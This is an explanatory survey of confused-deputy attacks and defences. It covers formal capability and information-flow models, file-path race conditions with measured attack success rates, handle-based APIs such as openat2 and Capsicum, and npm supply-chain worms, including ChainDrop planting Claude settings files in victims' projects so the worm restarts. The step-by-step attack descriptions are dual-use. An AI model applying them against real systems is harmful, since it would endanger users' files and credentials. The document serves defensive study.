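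This refutes the equivalence for systems with Property A. Ajay Chander, Drew Dean and John Mitchell had proved in 2001 that access lists and capabilities as rows are equivalent. The two results are compatible because the 2001 model of rows did not include Property A.

The capability rules are an idealization. Checking every value a program calculates would be slow, and most object-capability systems instead make references impossible to forge. Rajani and colleagues preferred an explicit policy because, without one, a system may define a program's authority as whatever references it obtains, so a bug that leaks a reference would break no rule. Firefox comes closer to the capability rules because it inspects objects that pass from one website's code to another's.

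### What counts as a confused-deputy attack

To prove anything about confused deputies, Rajani and colleagues first had to define what it means for a program to be safe from them, and they believed that nobody had done so formally before. They take a program with a gap where an attacker may insert any code, which runs with the attacker's rank. They also fix a set of locations that the attacker would like to change. The program is free of confused-deputy attacks if, for every piece of attacker code that lets it run to the end, each of these locations meets at least one of two conditions:

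1. **The attacker has no control.** The location ends up with the same value whatever code the attacker inserts, as long as the program finishes.
2. **The attacker needs no deputy.** Some code running alone, with only the attacker's rank and the same initial memory, could have left the same value there.

Their Example 1 is a simplified version of Hardy's compiler. The attacker's code runs first and can write to two locations, `SRC` for the source code and `OUT` for a reference to the output file. The compiler runs next, with the highest rank, and executes one command:

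```
(location that OUT refers to) := compile(contents of SRC)
```

The attacker puts a write reference for `BILL` into `OUT`. The access-control rules allow this because the attacker only stores the reference. The compiler then reads `OUT` and writes to `BILL`, which its rank permits. The first condition fails because different source code would leave different contents in `BILL`. The second also fails because the attacker cannot write to `BILL` without the compiler. The program therefore has a confused-deputy attack.

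Under the capability rules, the attacker's code must produce a write reference for `BILL` before it can store that reference, and the system halts the code at that point. If the attacker names a file they may write to, the compiler runs normally and the second condition holds. This agrees with the earlier claim by Miller and colleagues that an attacker cannot designate a resource they have no right to use.

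### Attacks that capabilities do not stop

In the next three examples the attacker never has to produce a forbidden reference:

- **Example 2, control of a value:** the deputy copies a number from a location that the attacker can write into a protected one. The attacker writes 42 in the first, and the deputy puts 42 in the second. Rajani and colleagues compare this to a web server that passes a visitor's malicious text to a database.
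- **Example 3, control of a branch:** the deputy reads a true-or-false value that the attacker can set. It writes 41 to a protected location if the value is true and 42 if it is false. Both numbers are in the deputy's own code, but the attacker decides which one it writes.
- **Example 4, a reference left in memory:** a location that the attacker can write already holds a write reference for a protected location. The attacker leaves it there and puts 42 in a second location. The deputy reads the reference from the first location, reads 42 from the second, and writes 42 to the protected location.

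All three programs fail both conditions of the definition, but the capability rules let them run because the deputy has a high enough rank for every reference it uses. Rajani and colleagues call the attack in Example 1 *explicit designation* because the attacker supplies the reference. In the other three, which they call *implicit designation*, the deputy already has the reference, in its code or in memory, and the attacker influences what it writes.

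Example 4 also shows a slip in their treatment of the compiler. They state that the capability rules protect it whatever memory contains at the start, but this is true only if `OUT` does not already hold a write reference for `BILL`. If it does, the attacker can leave that reference in place, choose the contents of `SRC`, and have the compiler write the result to `BILL`.

Whether Examples 2 and 3 are confused deputies depends on the definition. Hardy's compiler had two sources of authority and used the wrong one. The deputy in Example 2 has one source and writes exactly where its programmer intended. Its fault is that it uses the attacker's number without checking it, which Hardy's remedy was never meant to fix. But Miller and colleagues had defined a confused deputy as one that someone manipulates into using its authority inappropriately, and a database server that acts on a stranger's text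 surely fits that definition.

### When capabilities are enough

A deputy sometimes ought to let an untrusted user influence a protected location. For instance, a larger program should normally produce a larger bill. Rajani and colleagues therefore let a programmer mark a region as *endorsed*, which exempts it from the definition. In their Example 5, the compiler uses an endorsed region to calculate the charge from the user's source code and write it to `BILL`. Only that region is exempt, so the definition still covers the attack through `OUT`. But endorsement only records the programmer's intention. If an error in the billing calculation let users set their own charges, the definition would not cover it.

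Theorem 4 gives conditions under which the capability rules prevent every attack that the definition covers. Call a location *protected* if the attacker wants to change it and cannot do so directly. The conditions are:

- no location in memory holds a write reference for a protected location when the program starts;
- outside endorsed regions, no code that ranks above the attacker's reach contains such a reference.

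The proof is short. A deputy could get a write reference for a protected location from its own code, from memory or from the attacker. The two conditions rule out the first two sources, and the capability rules block the third. Outside endorsed regions, the deputy therefore never writes to a protected location, so the attacker cannot influence that location.

These conditions prevent the attacks by stopping the deputy from doing its job. A compiler that keeps statistics needs a reference to its statistics file, and under Theorem 4 it could use that reference only in an endorsed region, where the theorem gives no guarantee. Rajani and colleagues write that the restrictions "render the language useless for almost all practical purposes". Even a deputy that always writes the number 1 to a protected location violates them, although no attacker can affect what it does.

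### Tracking where values came from

Rajani and colleagues instead record the origin of each value. They start from the access-control rules and attach a label to everything a program calculates. A number written in the code gets the highest rank as its label. When a program reads a location, the result's label can be no higher than the rank of that location's owner. Before a write, the system checks the labels of both the value and the reference against the rank of the destination's owner. If either label is too low, the system halts the program unless the region is endorsed.

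In Example 2, the number 42 comes from a location the attacker can write to, so it has a low label and cannot go into a protected location. In Examples 1 and 4, the reference itself has a low label. The compiler can still write to a file the user owns, because a low label is high enough for a low-ranking owner. Designers have since applied similar origin checks to the arguments AI agents write.

This check does not catch Example 3. The numbers 41 and 42 have high labels because both are in the deputy's code, and the attacker influences only the choice between them. A second version of the rules also labels the point that the program has reached. When the program branches on a value, everything inside the branch takes on that value's label until the branch ends. The deputy in Example 3 then cannot write either number.

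With this full tracking, Theorem 6 shows that every program in the language is free of confused-deputy attacks outside endorsed regions, with no conditions on the code or the initial memory. The simpler tracking has less runtime overhead but still needs conditions, though these are somewhat weaker than those of Theorem 4.

The extra protection comes with false alarms. Examples 8 and 10 contain no attacker at all. In Example 8, a program copies a value from a location with a lower-ranking owner to one with a higher-ranking owner. In Example 10, it branches on a low-ranking value before writing to a higher-ranking location. This is how the four sets of rules treat the programs:

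| Program | Access control | Capabilities | Value tracking | Full tracking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Attacker supplies a reference | Attack works | Halted | Halted | Halted |
| 2. Attacker supplies a value | Attack works | Attack works | Halted | Halted |
| 3. Attacker controls a branch | Attack works | Attack works | Attack works | Halted |
| 4. Reference already in memory | Attack works | Attack works | Halted | Halted |
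| 8. Harmless copy | Runs | Runs | Halted | Halted |
| 10. Harmless branch | Runs | Runs | Runs | Halted |

Full tracking halts harmless programs because it enforces a stricter requirement than freedom from confused-deputy attacks. This requirement, called *information-flow integrity*, prevents low-ranking data from affecting high-ranking locations at all, whether or not an attacker wrote the data. Rajani and colleagues prove that it implies freedom from these attacks, but the reverse is false. Any useful deputy that accepts input from strangers and keeps its own records will conflict with this requirement, and its programmer must then decide which regions to endorse.

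## Operating systems add handles to name-based interfaces, 2004 to now

In the small language that Rajani and colleagues designed, a reference always leads to the same memory location. A file path can lead to different files at different times, because the kernel looks it up each time a program uses it and anyone who can change a directory along the path can redirect it. Operating systems and programming languages have gradually added ways for a program to keep a handle to an open directory or a running process and use it in later operations. Most of these additions still use file names, but they reduce the part of the lookup that other people can influence.

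### How a name comes to lead somewhere else

An attacker can mislead a program by changing the *binding* between a name and its resource, or by supplying a name whose target is ambiguous, as Vijayakumar, Schiffman and Jaeger (2012), in *A rose by any other name or an insane root?*, put it. On Unix systems, three features make this easy:

- **Symbolic links:** a symbolic link is a small file that contains another path. When the kernel meets one during a lookup, it normally continues from the path inside.
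- **The name `..`:** this stands for the directory one level up. If a web server adds a visitor's text to the path of its own directory, the text `../../etc/passwd` can lead out of that directory to the system's password file.
- **Process numbers:** Unix identifies each running process by a number and reuses the number after the process ends. A program that sends a "stop" signal to process 4021 may stop a newer process that has received the same number.

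A program can check a name before using it, but the name may change after the check. Vijayakumar, Ge and colleagues (2014), in *Jigsaw*, describe a university web server that can read files its students cannot. Students control their own pages, so the server makes sure that a page is not a symbolic link before opening it. The check can fail like this:

1. A visitor requests a student's page, and the server works out its path.
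2. The server asks the kernel whether the path leads to a symbolic link. The kernel looks up the path, finds an ordinary file and answers no.
3. The student replaces the page with a symbolic link of the same name that points to the password file.
4. The server calls `open()` with the path. The kernel looks it up again, follows the link, confirms that the server may read the password file and opens it.
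5. The server sends the password file to the visitor.

Programmers call this a *time-of-check-to-time-of-use* (TOCTOU) race. Both results were correct when the kernel returned them. The server is a confused deputy because the student chooses the file and the server's account supplies the authority.

*Atomicity for Agents* (2026), a paper on similar races in browser-using AI agents, describes the general remedy as binding early to a stable reference and doing everything else through it. The web server could open the page first and then examine the open file through its descriptor. But by then the kernel has already followed any links, and the descriptor does not record them. Vijayakumar and colleagues therefore recommend four system calls: examine the name, open it, examine the open file, and examine the name again to confirm that all the results match. Directories in the path can also be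 links, and guarding against those takes at least four extra calls for each part of the path. The documentation for Apache, a widely used web server, advised administrators to turn such checks off to make the server faster.

### How often an attacker wins the race

In *Taking Time Out of TOCTOU*, Naeem and Henry (2026) measured a race condition in runc, a program that starts *containers*, which are groups of processes confined to their own part of a Linux machine. An old version of runc checked the directory where it would attach a file system, then passed the directory's path to `mount()`, the call that attaches file systems. An attacker who swapped the directory for a symbolic link between these steps could expose the host machine's files inside a container.

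The gap lasted at most 28 microseconds in the median run, but the attack still succeeded in 603 of 2,000 attempts. In another 685, runc refused the swapped path, and in the remaining 712 the attacker lost the race. An attacker can improve these odds. When Naeem and Henry started 19 containers at once and ran four programs that kept swapping the directory, the attack succeeded in 94 of 100 launches.

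They also built a tool that pauses runc just before `mount()` and lets it continue once the swap is complete. With the pause, the attack succeeded in all 100 runs of the old version. A repaired version, which mounts through a descriptor, mounted the file system on the original directory in all 50 runs despite the swap. Because the pause ensured that the swap always finished before the mount, these 50 runs are much better evidence for the repair than failed attacks without the pause would be.

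Process numbers can be just as dangerous. A flaw in apport, which collects crash reports on Linux, let a user crash a privileged program and reuse its process number. The attack worked in all 200 of Naeem and Henry's attempts without any pause.

### The search for name-lookup flaws, 2012 to 2014

Vijayakumar, Schiffman and Jaeger released a tool called STING in 2012. It used a modified kernel to attack the name lookups of running programs across a whole system, and recorded each attacked call as vulnerable or defended. Naeem and Henry point out that a result of "defended" shows only that one attack failed.

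Two years later, Vijayakumar and colleagues estimated that 10 to 15 percent of the vulnerabilities reported each year came from programs that did not defend their lookups. Their new tool, JIGSAW, tried to protect existing programs without changing them. It tested whether a program checked its names and links, and inferred from this what the programmer had expected:

- If the program made no check, JIGSAW inferred that the programmer expected no attacker to control the lookup. It blocked the lookup whenever an attacker could control it.
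- If the program made a check, JIGSAW allowed an attacker to influence the lookup, but only if it ended at a file that the attacker could already access.

The second rule resembles one of the conditions in Rajani and colleagues' later definition, that the attacker needs no deputy. Vijayakumar and colleagues tried JIGSAW on five programs:

| Program | Places where it looks up a resource | Places without a check |
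|---|---|---|
| Apache | 20 | 13 (65%) |
| OpenSSH (remote login) | 17 | 3 (18%) |
| Samba (file sharing) | 210 | 132 (63%) |
| Winbind (account lookup) | 50 | 31 (62%) |
| Postfix (email) | 181 | 102 (56%) |

A missing check is harmless if no attacker can influence the lookup, but three of these places in Apache were open to attack on the group's own machine. Two were previously unknown flaws, one of which let a user make any file the server could read the password file for a website. The third was an unsafe default setting on two common versions of Linux. It let a user link a custom error page to a private file, and the group used it to view the password file on their own department's web server.

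JIGSAW's rules slowed Apache by about 5 percent. The tool could find only the lookups that tests triggered. Apache's own tests triggered 7 of them, and Vijayakumar and colleagues had to write more tests to reach 20.

The inference about programmers was sometimes wrong too. `cat` does not check for links, but an administrator may well want to run it on a file that another user controls. An Ubuntu machine ran small helper programs like this 36 times during startup, and the first rule would have blocked 9 of those runs, so Vijayakumar and colleagues had to exempt these programs. JIGSAW had to infer what programmers expected because `open()` gives a program no way to specify which directory a lookup should stay in.

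### `openat()` starts from an open directory

The `openat()` call opens a file using a directory descriptor, which is a handle, and a path name that starts from that directory. *OPEN(3P)* in the POSIX Programmer's Manual includes the call in the standard interface for Unix-like systems, and related calls rename and delete files in the same way.

In a 2018 discussion in *New AT_ flags for restricting pathname lookup*, a reader named eru asked why anyone needed this call when a program could join two paths or move into the directory first. Another reader replied that both methods were subject to races. If a program joins the paths, the kernel has to find the starting directory again at each use, and somebody may have replaced it. Kerrisk notes in *open.2* that a descriptor keeps referring to the same directory even after someone renames it.

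Plain `openat()` does not keep a lookup inside the starting directory. According to *man 2 openat*, the kernel ignores the descriptor if the path begins with a slash. The call also follows `..` and symbolic links out of the directory, according to a proposal from the developers of the Go programming language. The kernel still makes its usual check of the program's account, too. Much of the authority is therefore still ambient, even though the program chooses where the lookup starts.

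### Capsicum takes away the global names

A program that uses `openat()` can still call `open()`, and so can an attacker who takes over the program. *Capsicum* (Watson, Anderson and colleagues, 2010) describes extensions to FreeBSD, a Unix-like operating system, that let a program give up this option. The program first opens what it needs in the ordinary way. It then calls `cap_enter()` to enter *capability mode*, in which the kernel refuses requests that rely on global names, such as absolute paths, process numbers and network addresses. The program cannot leave this mode, and any process it starts is also in it.

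The program can still call `openat()` with a directory descriptor it holds, and the kernel keeps the lookup inside that directory. With a descriptor for `/lib`, for example, it can open `libc.so.7` but not `../etc/passwd` or `/etc/passwd`. The original design refused every path containing `..`, even one that ended inside the directory. This was because, if the kernel only stopped lookups from climbing above the top directory, two cooperating programs could move directories during a lookup so that it escaped.

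Capsicum also narrows what a descriptor permits. On ordinary Unix, a program that opens a file only for reading can still use the descriptor to change the file's permissions. Capsicum can wrap the descriptor in a capability that grants only rights chosen from a list of about 60. A program can make a new capability from one it holds, with fewer rights but not more, and pass it to another program. Passing on less authority than one holds is called *attenuation*.

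Capsicum adds `pdfork()`, which starts a process and returns a *process descriptor*. The program uses this handle to find out when the process ends, and closing it terminates the process. The handle completely replaces the process number, so the program cannot confuse two processes when a number is reused. Linux has a similar handle called a pidfd, but programs can still use process numbers.

Watson and colleagues converted several programs to test how much work Capsicum required. They added two lines to `tcpdump`, which displays network traffic and had a history of security flaws, to put it into capability mode just before it began to read traffic. A few more lines stopped it from reading what the user typed. In `gzip`, a file compressor, they moved the compression code into a separate process that receives one descriptor for input and another for output. This took 409 lines and made the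 source code about 16 percent longer.

Their largest example was Chromium, the browser on which Google Chrome is based. Chromium already had several ways to confine the processes that display web pages:

| System and method | Lines of code |
|---|---|
| Windows, access control lists | 22,350 |
| Linux, system-call filter (seccomp) | 11,301 |
| Linux, restricted root directory (chroot) | 605 |
| macOS, path-based policy (Seatbelt) | 560 |
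| Linux, administrator's policy (SELinux) | 200 |
| FreeBSD, Capsicum | 100 |

The comparison favors Capsicum partly because Chromium's developers had already split the browser into processes and written code to pass resources between them. But the longer versions did not always provide more protection. The Windows version could not protect files on many USB sticks, and the system-call filter let a confined process read any file the user could read.

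To measure speed, Watson and colleagues ran each operation in a loop for at least ten seconds and repeated the test ten times:

| Operation | Ordinary descriptor | Capsicum capability | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read 1 byte | 0.640 microseconds | 0.697 microseconds | 8.9% |
| Read 10,000 bytes | 1.534 microseconds | 1.601 microseconds | 4.4% |
| Write 1 byte | 0.576 microseconds | 0.634 microseconds | 10.0% |
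| Get information about an open object | 0.532 microseconds | 0.586 microseconds | 10.2% |

Using a capability added about 0.06 microseconds to each operation, which mattered less when the operation did more work. Starting a separate confined process took much longer, about 1.5 milliseconds. The confined `gzip` took 2.4 milliseconds longer than the ordinary one regardless of file size, and for files of about 512 kilobytes the difference was within 5 percent. Capsicum's own designers measured these times on 2010 hardware, but the results show that most of the added time came from dividing a program into processes rather than from using capabilities.

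### `openat2()` limits each lookup

Linux has not adopted capability mode. Since version 5.6 it has offered `openat2()`, which works like `openat()` but lets a program set limits on each lookup. The Linux manual's *openat2(2)* lists several, including:

- **`RESOLVE_BENEATH`:** the lookup fails if any step leaves the starting directory.
- **`RESOLVE_IN_ROOT`:** the kernel treats the starting directory as the root of the whole file system, so `..` and absolute links stay inside it.
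- **`RESOLVE_NO_SYMLINKS`:** the lookup fails if it meets a symbolic link.
- **`RESOLVE_NO_XDEV`:** the lookup fails if it crosses into another mounted file system.

As with `openat()`, the program supplies a handle for the starting directory and a name for the rest. But the kernel now applies the limits while it follows the path, so there is no gap between the check and the use.

Unlike the original Capsicum, `RESOLVE_BENEATH` allows `..` as long as the lookup stays inside the starting directory. If the kernel cannot verify this because a directory may have been moved during the lookup, it returns an error, and the program can try again. Watson and colleagues had considered more permissive designs of this sort and judged them riskier. FreeBSD's developers later added `O_BENEATH`, an option for keeping lookups inside a directory, but a bug made it effectively insecure. FreeBSD 13 replaced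 it with an option modeled on Linux's `RESOLVE_BENEATH`.

Some container software has adopted `openat2()`. The container program crun uses it to open the places where it attaches file systems, and *filepath-securejoin*, a Go library for handling paths safely, uses it wherever the kernel is new enough. C programmers have to make the system call directly because the main C library on Linux has no function for it.

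The limits also work only when a programmer asks for them. *Unsafe at Any Copy* (2022) concludes that `openat()` and `openat2()` reduce these attacks without eliminating them, since programmers still have to choose the right settings and make some checks themselves. It also describes a problem that a directory handle does not solve. Some file systems treat `Notes` and `notes` as two files and others as one, so a program that copies both from the first kind to the second may overwrite one with the other, even though both names stay inside the right directory.

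OpenBSD, another Unix-like system, limits programs without turning names into handles. Its `pledge()` call takes a list of promises about which parts of the kernel a program will use and restricts the program to those, according to slides from the BSDCan conference.

### Directory handles in programming languages

WASI is an interface that lets programs compiled to WebAssembly, a portable code format, run outside a web browser. Its file functions follow the pattern of `openat()`. The host, which is the software that runs the program, opens certain directories in advance and gives the program handles for them. The program can use names only inside these *preopened directories*. It needs no equivalent of `cap_enter()`, because it never had a function for opening an arbitrary path. But the protection depends on the host, and Neil (2025) warns in *Traversal-resistant file APIs* that some hosts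 do not fully enforce these limits.

The Rust library cap-std provides a type for an open directory, through which programs open files by relative name. A related convention makes the remaining ambient authority visible. Its documentation on Docs.rs defines ambient authority as anything a program can do to the outside world that a handle does not represent. The convention requires any function that uses such authority to take an extra argument of type `AmbientAuthority`. The argument contains no data and gives no permission, but it lets a reader search the code for every place where a program uses ambient authority. Rust does not enforce the convention by itself, so programmers have to check the libraries they use.

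Go added a similar type, `os.Root`, in version 1.24. Neil, who announced it for the Go team, recommends it for code that joins a fixed directory to a file name from elsewhere. The change can be a single line:

```go
// Before: join two strings and look up the result.
f, err := os.Open(filepath.Join(dir, name))

// After: open dir, then look up name inside it.
f, err := os.OpenInRoot(dir, name)
```

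In the first version, a `name` of `../../etc/passwd` or a symbolic link can lead out of `dir`. In the second, Go opens `dir` and returns an error if looking up `name` would lead outside it. Go has a handle to the directory by the time it looks up `name`, but the program still supplied the directory as text. In Go's source code, `OpenInRoot` opens `dir` again on every call. A program can instead call `os.OpenRoot` once and reuse the result to keep using the same directory, even if someone renames it.

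`os.Root` guards against things that ordinary users can create, such as symbolic links. It does not stop a lookup from crossing into another mounted file system, which normally only an administrator can set up. Node.js, a system for running JavaScript outside a browser, has no equivalent of `openat()`. When Go programs run on it, `os.Root` therefore stores only the directory's name, and the race is still possible.

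`os.Root` and cap-std help a well-meaning programmer keep a program from becoming a confused deputy. They don't confine a hostile program, because Go code can still call `os.Open` and Rust code can still use the standard file functions. Capability mode also limits the damage after an attacker takes over the program.

### Repairs that left a name behind

A program can use handles almost everywhere and still be vulnerable in the one place where it uses a name. Naeem and Henry tested repairs for race flaws in runc, rpm and other software. All 22 repairs they tried against the original attack stopped it. They then tested 14 repairs against variants of the attack, often aimed at places where the repaired code still used a path. Twelve of the 14 stopped the variants.

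One of the two failures was in rpm, which installs software on many Linux systems. Version 4.18.0 used descriptors for most changes to a file's permissions. But when an upgrade left a file's contents unchanged, rpm still changed the permissions by name. Naeem and Henry made the name refer to a different file at that moment, and rpm made that file, previously private to its owner, readable and writable by everyone. Version 4.18.1 made the change through the open descriptor, and the same attack failed. Debian 12 still shipped a package with the incomplete repair, while Debian's security tracker listed it as fixed.

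The other failure was in chrony, which keeps a computer's clock correct. The attack succeeded only once in 1,200 ordinary attempts, so someone who tested the repair by repeating the attack a few hundred times could easily have concluded that the repair worked.

Some system calls, such as `mount()`, accept only paths, so a program that has carefully opened the right directory must convert its handle back into a name. Linux lets it do this through special paths such as `/proc/self/fd/7`, which refers to whatever is open as descriptor 7. crun first switched to such paths without checking what it had opened, so it needed a second fix. The newer Linux calls `open_tree()` and `move_mount()` accept descriptors directly.

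### The costs of working with handles

Programs often look for files that their programmers never think about. After Watson and colleagues put `tcpdump` into capability mode, it could no longer turn network addresses into readable names. The standard library code that does this reads a configuration file, `/etc/resolv.conf`, only when a program first needs it, and by then `tcpdump` had given up the ability to open files by path. Watson and colleagues fixed this by sending the lookups to a separate program that could still read the file. They recommend watching a program run to discover what it needs, though this may miss files that it rarely opens.

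Even when a process asks the kernel to run a program through a descriptor, the program file normally contains the path of another program, the *linker*, which loads its libraries. Capsicum therefore had to start the linker directly and give it handles for the library directories.

The resulting errors can be confusing. Capsicum introduced an error code, `ENOTCAPABLE`, so that programmers could distinguish a missing right from other failures. But in Watson and colleagues' published trace of the `tcpdump` problem, the message was "Function not implemented", which does not suggest a blocked configuration file. On Linux, a program that uses `openat2()` has to handle an error that may mean an attack or an innocent change to a directory. Strict limits can also break working systems. The Linux manual warns that programs that refuse all symbolic links will stop working if a new operating system release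 replaces a directory with one.

Dividing a program into processes can introduce new mistakes. Watson and colleagues were surprised that the confined `gzip` at first ran faster than the original. They had forgotten to pass the user's chosen compression level to the new process, so it was using the wrong method. They considered the difficulty of programming this way the largest problem with Capsicum and similar systems.

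Configuration files pose a lasting problem because they contain text. A web server's configuration gives the location of its log file as a path, and a descriptor could not replace that path because it ends with its process. Some part of the server has to turn the path into a handle, preferably before the server starts reading requests from strangers. A program also cannot always confine a name to one directory. Neil advises against `os.Root` for a command that writes its output wherever the user asks, because the user may legitimately choose any location on the machine.

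Something also has to open the first directory. Under Capsicum, the program opens it with its user's authority before entering capability mode. Under WASI, the host opens it, and in Go, `os.OpenRoot` opens it from an ordinary path. Watson and colleagues also suggest a file-selection window that runs with the user's authority and gives the program a handle only for the file the user picks.

In an operating system built on capabilities throughout, the first program receives authority over the whole machine and passes parts of that authority to the programs it starts. Redox, which is written in Rust, and Google's Fuchsia are recent operating systems with capability-based designs. Capsicum instead keeps the Unix interface so that programmers can convert one program at a time.

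## Third-party packages and plugins that run with the host's authority

Capsicum and the other kernel mechanisms apply the same restrictions to all the code in a process, although strangers may have written most of it. Programmers save work by importing *packages*, bundles of code that other people publish. Most JavaScript programmers get theirs from npm, a public registry with an installation program of the same name. A package often has *dependencies*, other packages that it imports, and all of this code runs in the same process as the program that imported the first package.

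### What a date formatter can reach

Suppose Ann writes a weather program for Node.js and imports `nice-date`, an imaginary package that turns a date into text such as "5 December". The package needs only the date that her program passes to it. Its next update could still include this line:

```js
const notes = require("node:fs").readFileSync("/ann/notes", "utf8");
```

`require` returns the built-in file module to any code that supplies the module's name, whichever package the code came from. The file module passes the path to the kernel, which receives only a read request for `/ann/notes` from a process running under Ann's account. The line therefore reads the file using two names and no credential.

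JavaScript would allow a safer arrangement because code cannot forge a reference to an object. A package that started with no references and received only a date could do nothing but calculate. Node.js removes this protection by letting packages get powerful objects by name, like the Java classes in Frantz's example.

Cornelissen and Balliu (2025), in *NodeShield*, sort the sensitive resources of Node.js into seven groups, and `nice-date` can use all of them:

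- **Files:** it can read or change any file that Ann can.
- **Network:** it can contact any server that Ann's computer can reach.
- **Commands:** it can start any program that Ann could start from the shell.
- **System information:** it can read environment variables, where developers often keep passwords and access tokens.
- **Code evaluation:** it can run text as code, including text that it has just downloaded.
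- **Native code:** it can load machine code, which ignores any checks made in JavaScript.
- **Cryptography:** it can encrypt data, as ransomware does.

The package also shares memory with the rest of the program, so it can replace a built-in function that other packages call. Running the whole program in a container limits the damage, but every package inside still has all the access that the program legitimately needs, as Ferreira, Jia and colleagues (2021) point out in *Containing Malicious Package Updates in npm with a Lightweight Permission System*.

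A real package, `rate-map`, was about as simple as `nice-date` and converted a number between 0 and 1 into a number in another range. Cornelissen and Balliu describe a malicious version that used the file module to rewrite a different package, `dl-tar`, breaking the installer for the PureScript programming language.

A malicious package can act before Ann runs her program, because it can include an *install script*, which npm traditionally ran as soon as it had downloaded the package. Zimmermann, Staicu and colleagues note in *Small World with High Risks* (2019) that such scripts run with the user's operating-system permissions. In July 2018 an attacker took over the account of a *maintainer*, someone allowed to publish new versions of a package, and released a version of `eslint-scope` whose install script stole npm credentials. Ferreira and colleagues put the number of affected accounts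 at about 4,500.

### The theft from Copay wallets in 2018

Later that year, an attacker used `event-stream`, a package for processing streams of data, to steal from users of a Bitcoin wallet called Copay. Arvanitis, Ntousakis and colleagues, in *A Systematic Analysis of the Event-Stream Incident*, estimate that `event-stream` had about two million downloads a week. According to npm's *Details about the event-stream incident* (2018), the attack worked like this:

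1. The attacker gained the maintainer's trust and took over the package.
2. On September 9, the attacker released a version that imported a second package, `flatmap-stream`, which contained the malicious code.
3. When a project loaded `flatmap-stream`, the code read the project's description from an environment variable and used it as a key to decrypt a hidden program. Only Copay's description was the right key, so the package did nothing harmful in other projects.
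4. When a Copay developer built a new release, the decrypted program wrote more code into another dependency, which the build scripts then packed into the wallet.
5. On customers' devices, this code looked for accounts holding more than 100 Bitcoin or 1,000 Bitcoin Cash and sent their private keys to the attacker.

npm's security team learned of the attack on November 26, eleven weeks after step 2. No permission check failed in steps 3 to 5. The developer's account could write to the project's files, and the wallet had to be able to read its own keys. Neither the developer's computer nor the wallet distinguished a stream-processing package from the code that needed this access.

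### Worms that publish themselves

In September 2025, a *worm* called Shai-Hulud attacked npm. A worm is a program that copies itself from one victim to the next. Datamation's *Wormable Malware Hits npm Supply Chain* dates the first infected package to September 14. The worm searched each victim's machine for credentials and posted them in a public repository on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. It spread with stolen npm *tokens*, secret strings that let a program publish packages. Each token allowed a new round of infections, according to Help Net Security's *Self-replicating worm hits 180+ npm packages in (largely) automated supply chain attack*.

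That worm infected more than 180 packages, and the attacks continued in 2026. Unit 42 (2026), a security research group, counted 373 malicious versions of 169 npm packages by the end of May 11. A larger attack, by a worm called ChainDrop, began on August 4. Microsoft found it in more than 400 packages, and a Russian news report, *Новый червь ChainDrop поразил более 400 NPM-пакетов* (2026), gives 2,212 malicious releases of 444 packages. The security company Aikido counted at least 868 packages, according to CPO Magazine's *Self-Propagating Malware ChainDrop Hits Over 400 NPM Packages* (2026). *ChainDrop Worm Hits 400 npm Packages with Two Billion Monthly Installs* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that the packages together normally had over two billion installs a month, but that figure is not a count of infected machines.

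Microsoft's analysis describes how ChainDrop spread:

1. A developer installs an infected package, and npm runs its `preinstall` script before the installation finishes.
2. The script starts the worm, which collects credentials from files, environment variables and command-line tools. It looks in more than 140 places, according to the Russian report.
3. If the worm finds an npm token, it looks up which packages the token's owner can publish.
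4. It downloads the latest version of each, adds itself and a `preinstall` script, raises the version number and publishes the result.
5. If it finds GitHub credentials, it also adds settings files for Claude and the editor Visual Studio Code to the victim's projects. Using either tool on one of those projects can then restart the worm.

An npm token is explicitly designated authority, because a program must present it to publish. But developers kept their tokens in files and variables that every program on their account could read. The worm's ambient authority over files was therefore enough to obtain explicit authority over packages, often all the packages that a token's owner maintained. In some projects, the worm could instead publish through the automated release system. Microsoft notes that those packages could carry valid proof of origin, because they did come from the project's own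 system.

GitHub, which runs npm, had released a partial remedy a month earlier. Version 12 of npm runs dependencies' install scripts only if the developer has approved them (GitHub, *npm install-time security and GAT bypass2fa deprecation*, 2026). This blocks ChainDrop's usual first step, and Microsoft advised developers to upgrade. But an approved script still runs with the developer's full authority. The change also does not affect code that runs when a program imports a package, so it would not have stopped the attack on Copay. GitHub (2026) observes that attackers prefer install scripts because they do not have to wait for anyone to use the package.

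### How far one maintainer reaches

Zimmermann and colleagues measured how many packages an attacker could affect by taking over one account. They used npm's records of every release up to April 2018 to build a graph of 676,539 packages, with a link wherever one imported another. The *reach* of a package is the set of packages that import it, directly or through others. A maintainer's reach combines the reach of all the packages that he or she can publish. The results are now history, and npm has grown since:

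| Measure, April 2018 | Result |
|---|---|
| Other packages that an average package relies on | 79 |
| Maintainers that an average package relies on | 39 |
| Maintainers who could each affect more than 10,000 packages | 391 |
| Maintainers who could together affect more than half of npm | 20 |
| Packages that `event-stream` could affect | 5,466 |
| Other packages with at least the reach of `event-stream` | 1,165 |

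Zimmermann and colleagues chose the 20 maintainers by repeatedly adding whoever increased the group's reach the most. This method does not always find the best combination, so a smaller group might have been enough. But reach is an upper limit on the damage, because a malicious update affects only the projects that install it, and many developers pin their dependencies to particular versions.

Many npm packages did only simple calculations and needed no access to files or the network. Ferreira and colleagues searched the code of 604,159 npm packages from February 2018 for imports of sensitive built-in modules. Only 4.7 percent of packages used the network directly, 15.6 percent used files and 2.1 percent started other programs. With dependencies included, 31.9 percent needed no permissions, while 58.7 percent needed the broadest one, "all", which covers techniques such as running text as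 code or changing built-in objects. Most packages that needed "all" did so only because of something they imported. The method also overstated the need somewhat. A manual check of 30 packages found that it had given 7 of them "all" unnecessarily.

More recent figures support the same conclusion. For their 2025 paper, Cornelissen and Balliu generated 143 lists of the resources that projects and their dependencies needed. On average, a list covered 78 dependencies, and each dependency needed 0.82 of the seven groups of resources. That average may be too high, because many of the projects contained packages that Cornelissen and Balliu had chosen because they use sensitive resources.

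### Permissions for a whole process

Designers have tried to limit packages and plugins at several levels. The choice of level determines what a malicious `nice-date` could still do:

| What the limits apply to | Examples | What `nice-date` could use |
|---|---|---|
| The whole process | Deno, Node.js permissions | Everything that the weather program may use |
| Each package | LavaMoat, NodeShield | Only what a policy grants to `nice-date` |
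| Each function | Pony | Only what its caller passes to it |
| Each plugin | Browser extensions | Everything that the surrounding plugin may use |

Deno is an alternative to Node.js in which a program starts without access to files or the network. The person who runs it grants access with flags:

```
deno run --allow-net=api.weather.example --allow-read=/ann/weather main.js
```

Node.js now has a similar system, which users turn on with the `--permission` flag. Its developers describe it as a seat belt for trusted code and do not promise that it will stop malicious code.

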